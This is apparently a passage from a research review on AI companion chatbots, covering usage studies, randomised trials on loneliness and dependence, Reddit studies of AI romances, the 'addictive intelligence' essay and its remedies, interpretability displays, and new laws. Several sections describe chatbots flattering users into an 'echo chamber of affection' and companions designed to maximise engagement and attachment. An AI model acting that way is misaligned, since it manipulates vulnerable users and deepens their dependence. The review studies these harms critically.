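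The usage data and the trial gave opposite results on voice. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations on the platform, most emotional cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice chats as in text. In the trial, they were more common in text. The most likely reason is that ordinary users choose how to talk, and people who want an emotional conversation may prefer to speak. The trial assigned participants at random, so it is better evidence of the effect of voice itself, but it is imperfect because the prompts also changed the chatbot's personality.

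The survey and the trial agree more closely on heavy use. In the survey, problematic use correlated at about 0.3 with both the length and the frequency of sessions. In the trial, the 10% of participants who used ChatGPT most had significant increases in dependence and problematic use and a drop in socialising. The most common condition among them was the engaging voice with no set topic. The favourable scores for voice assume equal time spent, and this pattern is a further reason not to treat them as evidence that voice is safer in practice.

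### Posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI

The Reddit community r/MyBoyfriendIsAI is for people who describe their chatbot as a partner. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) studied 1,506 of its posts from December 2024 to August 2025, when it had more than 27,000 members. Members wrote about wedding rings, portraits of themselves with their companions, and grief when an update changed a companion's personality. One who temporarily lost access to a model wrote that "it felt like my heart was ripped from my chest."

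The researchers used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to classify the posts. It labelled 10.2% as describing a relationship that began unintentionally, often while the person was using a chatbot for work or a creative project, and 6.5% as describing a deliberate search for a companion. The other posts, more than four in five, did not clearly describe either. The partner was on ChatGPT in 36.7% of posts, Character.AI in 2.6% and Replika in 1.6%, though Replika users have their own forum.

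Of the posts, 25.4% described a clear net benefit and 3.0% a net harm. Reduced loneliness appeared in 12.2%, emotional dependency in 9.5%, avoidance of human relationships in 4.3% and suicidal thoughts in 1.7%. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write that 71.0% reported no negative effects, but people posting, for example, a portrait of their companion were not asked about them. The percentages are also shares of posts, not people, and one enthusiastic member may have written many posts.

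The choice of posts probably makes users' experiences look more positive than they are. Reddit's interface gave the researchers only the top-ranked posts, and members of a supportive community are likely to vote for happy or moving stories. Someone whose relationship with a chatbot ended badly may have left the community. The moderators also ask for a supportive tone. They forbid debate about whether AI is conscious because it tends to derail discussion, so posts questioning whether a companion feels anything will be scarce.

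The labels are uncertain. When the researchers repeated the task with another model, GPT-5-nano, the two models agreed only moderately. On questions that allowed several answers, such as which benefits a post described, about half of the answers that either model chose were chosen by both (an average overlap of 0.506). On single-answer questions, the correlation between the models was 0.516. The choice of model could therefore easily explain the gap between 10.2% and 6.5%. The gap between 25.4% and 3.0% is too large to explain this way, although the selection of posts could still account for much of it.

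Two later studies by other groups drew on a wider range of posts. For *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi (2026) searched the full post histories of 60 Reddit communities and selected 3,383 posts from 2017 to 2025 in which people disclosed a romance with an AI. Over time, the discussion moved from happy intimacy towards technical problems, company rules and real-life consequences. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) reported that explicitly positive accounts of intimacy made up only 6% of the posts.

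Fabes analysed 5,504 posts from eight sets of companion communities. Only 45% were about the writer's own relationship with a bot, even though he had searched for phrases such as "I love" and "soulmate". Of those posts, 33% expressed positive emotion, 18% negative and 16% a mixture. There were under two positive posts for every negative one, whereas in r/MyBoyfriendIsAI there were more than eight reports of benefit for every report of harm (25.4% against 3.0%). Emotional tone and net benefit are different measures, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat the r/MyBoyfriendIsAI figures as typical of companion users. Fabes also used language models to label posts, but he had a human check 125 of them, who agreed with the models about 87% of the time. In all three studies, changes and faults in the software were a major part of these relationships.

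### Trials that included people without a chatbot

Other researchers have compared using a chatbot with not using one, which the OpenAI trial did not do. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure of how satisfied people are with their social lives and sense of belonging. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could have missed effects as small as those in the OpenAI trial.

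People who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had done more good for their relationships, but their social health scores were no better. Self-reports of a chatbot's effects may therefore differ from other measures, which is a problem for the Reddit data because they consist entirely of self-reports. The trial also gives some evidence against companions being unusually habit-forming. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

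A larger trial from the University of British Columbia added a comparison with human company. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues had 296 first-semester students spend two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with an AI designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and that the chatbot did no better than the journal. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. New students may benefit more than most people from texting a classmate, since they might later meet. Even so, the trial is the best evidence here that feeling supported by a chatbot for a few minutes a day does not make someone less lonely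 after two weeks.

De Freitas and colleagues, by contrast, concluded in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) that the apps ease loneliness, based on chat logs, app reviews and people's conversations with companions. AI Frontiers quotes the objection that such work covers only short-term effects. The results need not conflict, because a conversation can make someone feel less lonely for an evening without changing how lonely they are in general.

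The trials and the Reddit posts also involve different kinds of users. Fang, Guingrich, Li and their colleagues recruited people and gave them a chatbot, and 71.5% of the participants in the OpenAI trial had never used a companion. The members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI had found a chatbot they liked and kept using it. Some of them may get a benefit that the average recruit does not, and some may be harmed in ways that a few minutes of use a day would never cause.

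The longest follow-up, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbot predicted lower well-being, which the researchers link to less contact with other people. They corrected statistically for the 63% who did not return but did not assign anyone to keep or give up a companion, so users whose friendships were already fading might have kept the chatbot for that reason.

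## The "addictive intelligence" argument and its proposed remedies

Mahari and Pataranutaporn (2024) warned in *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'* that people might come to prefer AI companions to one another. The short opinion piece, published in MIT Technology Review in August 2024, mixes research findings with forecasts and policy ideas. At the time, Mahari was studying for a law degree at Harvard and a doctorate at the MIT Media Lab. Almost all of the evidence on companion use appeared after the essay was published.

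### The steps of the argument

Mahari and Pataranutaporn begin by saying that people worry too much about "subversion", such as AI escaping human control, and too little about "seduction", or AI that people want too much. They do not try to compare the size of the two risks.

They then argue that generative AI differs from the novels, television and social media that earlier critics called addictive. Those depend on people to make the content, whereas a language model can produce endless material to suit one person's tastes. That difference is real, but the claim that it makes AI more addictive is conjecture. To support it, they quote a warning from OpenAI's chief technology officer that AI could be "extremely addictive", which is an opinion rather than a finding.

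The step in the argument with the most research behind it concerns sycophancy. Mahari and Pataranutaporn use the word broadly to mean that AI reflects whatever users believe it to be. They write that people who see or want a caring AI use language that makes it act caring, which creates an "echo chamber of affection". They appear to be referring to the priming experiment, which gave better evidence of a downward spiral than of an affectionate one.

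They also say their research shows that people engage more with AI versions of people they admire. In an interview for the Center for Humane Technology's *Echo Chambers of One* (2025), Pataranutaporn described an experiment in which students learned from a virtual Elon Musk. Learning from it helped students who liked Musk and had the opposite effect on those who did not. The experiment was about teaching, and companions may work differently.

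Mahari and Pataranutaporn also suggest that AI companions could do lasting harm. A companion with no needs lets a person take without giving, which could wear away the person's ability to deal with people who have desires of their own. They call this result "digital attachment disorder", which is their own term and not a diagnosis. The idea was conjecture when they wrote the essay, and the later trials did not show such a loss, although those trials lasted only a few weeks.

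Finally, they argue that companies will have reason to build such products. Internet platforms already use "dark patterns", design choices that keep people engaged, and the essay predicts, based on the history of social media, that the same incentives will lead to companions offering "hedonism as a service". In the 2025 interview, Pataranutaporn suggested that charging a subscription instead of selling attention might weaken the incentive. Maes replied that companies would still want users' data, and that a chatbot that remembers past conversations is harder to leave.

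### The claim about sexual role-play

As evidence that AI companionship had already arrived, the essay says that an analysis of a million ChatGPT logs found sexual role-play to be the second most popular use of AI. The figure comes from *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a study of how websites restrict the use of their content for AI. Pataranutaporn was not a co-author of that study. The team sorted 100 conversations by hand to see what people used ChatGPT for, then had the language model GPT-4o label 1,000 conversations chosen at random from a collection of a million. Sexual role-play made up 12% of the 1,000.

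If the labels are right, a random sample of 1,000 is big enough to put the share in the whole collection at roughly 10 to 14%. The bigger problem is whose conversations these were. From April 2023 to May 2024, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered them for *WildChat* by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a website used mainly by AI developers. Visitors needed no account but had to agree twice to let the researchers collect and share their chats. The logs came from 204,736 internet addresses.

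Free and anonymous access may attract people who don't want sexual conversations on their own ChatGPT accounts. A small number of people can also produce a large part of the logs. One prompt for getting round the chatbot's restrictions appears 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that heavy users are more dominant in WildChat than in a random sample of conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Longpre and colleagues warned that the logs might not be representative, but the essay omits this warning.

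Studies by the AI companies give much lower figures. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) put games and role-play of all kinds at 0.4% of messages from consumer accounts. Anthropic reported in 2025 that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Both companies were studying their own products, and Anthropic prohibits sexually explicit content. But small differences in method can't explain a thirtyfold gap between two sets of ChatGPT data. The essay's claim is almost certainly wrong about ChatGPT as a whole, and the data don't measure AI use in general. Maes expects such conversations to be much more common on Replika and Character.AI, which neither company's study covers.

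*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) nevertheless repeats the claim that sexual role-play is ChatGPT's second most common use.

### Is "addiction" the right word?

Mahari said in Pondering AI's *Regulating Addictive AI with Robert Mahari* (2025) that researchers disagree about what addiction means. The definitions he had found usually involved a recurring behaviour with negative consequences. He thought it was easy to see why people would keep returning to an AI companion, but harder to say what harm it caused them.

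Some users describe a loss of control. One person whose AI companion had changed kept trying to restore it from old conversations, despite knowing the attempt would fail again, and wrote on Reddit, "I'm addicted and I can't stop". Addiction also does not have to involve a drug. The World Health Organization, for example, recognises gambling disorder and gaming disorder.

However, its definition of gaming disorder requires more than heavy use. The person must have impaired control, put gaming ahead of other activities and continue despite harm, normally for at least a year. The four-week OpenAI trial was too short to test for that. Heavy use can also be a response to loneliness, in which case treating the chatbot as the problem would miss the cause.

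Calling people addicted makes it easier to justify policies that overrule what they say they want. "Emotional dependence" and "problematic use" are safer terms for most of the existing evidence because they are what the questionnaires measured, though some people may still be addicted.

### Four remedies and their objections

Mahari and Pataranutaporn themselves raise a personal liberty objection to all of the essay's remedies. They compare government control of AI relationships to laws against adultery, which liberal societies have rightly rejected. Mahari added in the podcast that smokers can harm bystanders or burden the health system, whereas someone absorbed in an AI companion may harm nobody else. They answer the objection in part by arguing that consent may not mean much when a user has nobody else to talk to and a company's system has learned what appeals to them. But regulators could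 take that argument far enough to dismiss the choices of the people who value companions most.

An **engagement tax** would charge a company more the more people used its AI, so it would have less to gain from keeping them talking. Mahari and Pataranutaporn hope this would encourage regular but short sessions, and they suggest spending the revenue on places where people can meet, such as parks and art centres. Mahari later worried that companies would pass the cost on to their most vulnerable users. Time is also a crude measure of harm, because a tax on minutes would treat an hour of language practice like an hour with a manipulative companion, and the links found so far between time spent and loneliness are very weak.

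**Regulation by design** means building safeguards into the product, as toy makers do when they make toys too big for an infant to swallow. For AI companions, the aim would be a chatbot that remains useful but is less attractive as a substitute for people. Developers might train models towards that goal or find and remove the parts of a model that cause harmful behaviour. This is harder than checking a toy's size because there is no agreed measure of when a chatbot has become too attractive a substitute. A milder version would warn users about the risks, as the pictures on cigarette packets do, without changing the chatbot.

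**Testing with vulnerable users.** Developers usually test models on fixed sets of questions, which cannot show what happens when a particular person talks to a chatbot repeatedly. Mahari and Pataranutaporn want standard tests with diverse groups, including vulnerable people. But such tests could expose those people to the harm being studied, and a short test could miss harm that takes months to develop. Using simulated users avoids exposing real people. In 2025, Archiwaranguprok, Pataranutaporn and colleagues used simulations based on real cases to study risks including addiction, psychosis and suicide. The reliability of such simulations depends on how accurately they model people's reactions. Mahari also fears that a focus on children and people with mental illness will distract from the possibility that everyone is susceptible.

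Under **legal dynamism**, the rules would change with the user's condition, much as stock exchanges pause trading after a sharp fall. A companion could become more charming or flirtatious if the user wanted, as long as the user showed no signs of isolation or addiction. This would restrict fewer people than a uniform rule. But a company would have to monitor its users' mental states, and Mahari pointed out that it could use the same intimate data to sell them things or even blackmail them.

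He suggested that simply counting hours of use might be enough. An app could ask whether all is well after six hours of use in a day, or lock the user out until later in the week. That would be less invasive, though it has the same weakness as the tax. An adaptive rule could also do harm even when it works as intended, by making a companion colder just when a lonely person relies on it most.

The essay acknowledges that regulation could hurt people who need company and drive providers to countries with looser rules. Mahari said in the podcast that building a large language model is hard but putting a companion app on top of an existing one is easy, so users could find a replacement. He concluded that the safest product would ideally also be the one people liked best. The essay says that reducing loneliness and boredom would be the most effective solution, but it gives little detail on how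 to do so.

Mahari later conceded that the essay "didn't really offer concrete solutions". It is better read as a list of research ideas, some of which Pataranutaporn has since pursued.

### Neural transparency

One of those ideas was to use mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network works internally. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) used it to show people, before they talked to a chatbot, how it was likely to behave. Their tool is for people who create their own chatbots by writing a system prompt, such as "be a supportive friend".

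To measure a trait such as empathy, the researchers gave the language model Llama-3.2-3B pairs of opposite instructions, one asking for empathy and the other for detachment. They had it answer 40 questions under each instruction and recorded its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. Subtracting the average activations for detached answers from those for empathetic ones gave a direction, *b*, that represents empathy. When a user writes a new system prompt, the tool takes the activations at its last word or word fragment, *a*, and calculates how far they point in that direction:

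score = (*a* · *b*) / ‖*b*‖

A positive score predicts empathy and a negative one the opposite. The tool scores eight pairs of opposite traits this way and shows the results as a "sunburst", a ring of wedges in which longer wedges mean stronger traits.

To check the scores, the researchers had another model write prompts that called for each trait at five strengths. The scores followed the requested strength closely for empathy, toxicity and three other traits (R² of 0.73 to 0.90, where 1 is a perfect fit). The fit was only moderate (about 0.56) for sycophancy and weak (0.34) for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. The check also didn't test whether the scores matched how the finished chatbots behaved.

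In the user study, 80 people designed a chatbot for emotional support, predicted its traits and talked to it for up to ten minutes. About half saw the sunburst first. Participants' predictions differed reliably from the tool's scores on 11 of 15 traits. They expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores indicated.

Part of this apparent blind spot may come from the scales. A full score meant that a prompt matched the most extreme examples the researchers had generated, whereas a participant might give 10 out of 10 to any very kind chatbot. People were good at judging which prompts would produce more of a trait, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the way they converted the ratings may have made people look worse at predicting than they were.

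People who saw the sunburst rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 on average. But compared with the other group, they did not revise their prompts more often, design chatbots with different traits or feel better able to predict unintended behaviour. They trusted their chatbots more at the end (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7, p = 0.042), though their trust had not risen reliably more during the session. A safety tool that increases trust without leading to safer chatbots could do harm. Karny and colleagues take the more hopeful view that the display supports informed consent.

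The first tool gave a single preview, but a chatbot's behaviour can shift during a conversation, so Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn built a version that updates after every message (*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, 2026). They used a larger model and six traits, and the scores matched the requested strengths much more closely (R² of at least 0.90). In their experiment, 246 people had two ten-minute conversations, the first without a display. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned people to no display, a fixed sunburst or the updating version, then asked them to rate the chatbot's traits.

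People with either display gave ratings closer to the chatbot's average scores than people without one did, by 0.36 standard deviations (p = 0.008). Ratings were closer with the updating display than with the fixed one, by 0.32 (p = 0.037). People without a display became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, but those with a display did not. The effects are modest, and the researchers had not registered their predictions in advance.

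They are also easier to achieve than they sound, because the researchers graded participants against the same scores that the updating display had shown them. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge a whole conversation and could not copy one reading. A larger concern is that the scores may be wrong. One participant ignored the display, read the replies and called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic". The tool had scored the chatbot as unempathetic on every turn, so the researchers counted this as a large error. If the replies were kind, the participant may have been right about what matters to a user. The experiment shows that people can learn to read the display, but not that doing so protects them from dependence or bad advice.

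### Endings and new laws

Protecting users can also cause distress. When Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, some users described their companions as "lobotomized". In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied such losses through about 800 posts from five Reddit communities. People who described their companion in human terms tended to express more intense grief, and those who thought the loss was reversible often kept trying to undo it.

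The researchers conclude that people who ended the relationship themselves found more closure, although their own summary table lists repeated attempts to fix things for that group too. They propose, but have not tested, designs such as a companion with a fixed lifespan or one that encourages its user to message a friend. The posts still give regulators good reason to consider how a restriction will affect people who are already attached.

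The essay's complaint about "the lack of interest lawmakers have shown" in such harms is now out of date. In October 2025, California enacted SB 243, which requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide and to tell users that they are talking to AI if they might think otherwise. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. A New York law requires similar reminders for users of all ages. These rules are a simple form of regulation by design, close to the pop-up that Mahari suggested. They do much less about the commercial incentives at the centre of the essay. California's legislators dropped an earlier provision against unpredictable rewards that encourage excessive use.

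### How Pataranutaporn's public position has changed

Pataranutaporn told the Center for Humane Technology in 2025 that the danger had been "hypothetical" when he and Mahari wrote about it. He was shocked to learn soon afterwards about Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself after months of intense conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Setzer had died in February 2024, before the essay appeared, but the case became widely known only when his mother sued the company that October.

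By the time of the interview, Pataranutaporn was emphasizing measurement more. He called for "human benchmarks" to test whether a new model made people lonelier or more dependent, and said that better technology would not be enough without regulation and civic education. He also said the OpenAI trial showed that short use helped people and that the benefit faded beyond a certain point, but the trial could not show this because people chose how long to talk.

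In MIT News' *3 Questions* (2026), Pataranutaporn joked that it would be easier to know what to do if AI looked like the Terminator, restating the essay's contrast between subversion and seduction. His proposed remedy was now more specific. He compared neural transparency to a brain scan and said that problems should be prevented while someone is still designing a chatbot. However, his own study had not found that people given the neural transparency tool designed their chatbots any differently.

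He has also become more open to well-designed companions. The 2024 essay presented companions mainly as a temptation to withdraw from other people. In 2026, he and his co-authors wrote that bonds with AI companions are not inherently harmful and that companions could serve as "bridges" to human relationships.
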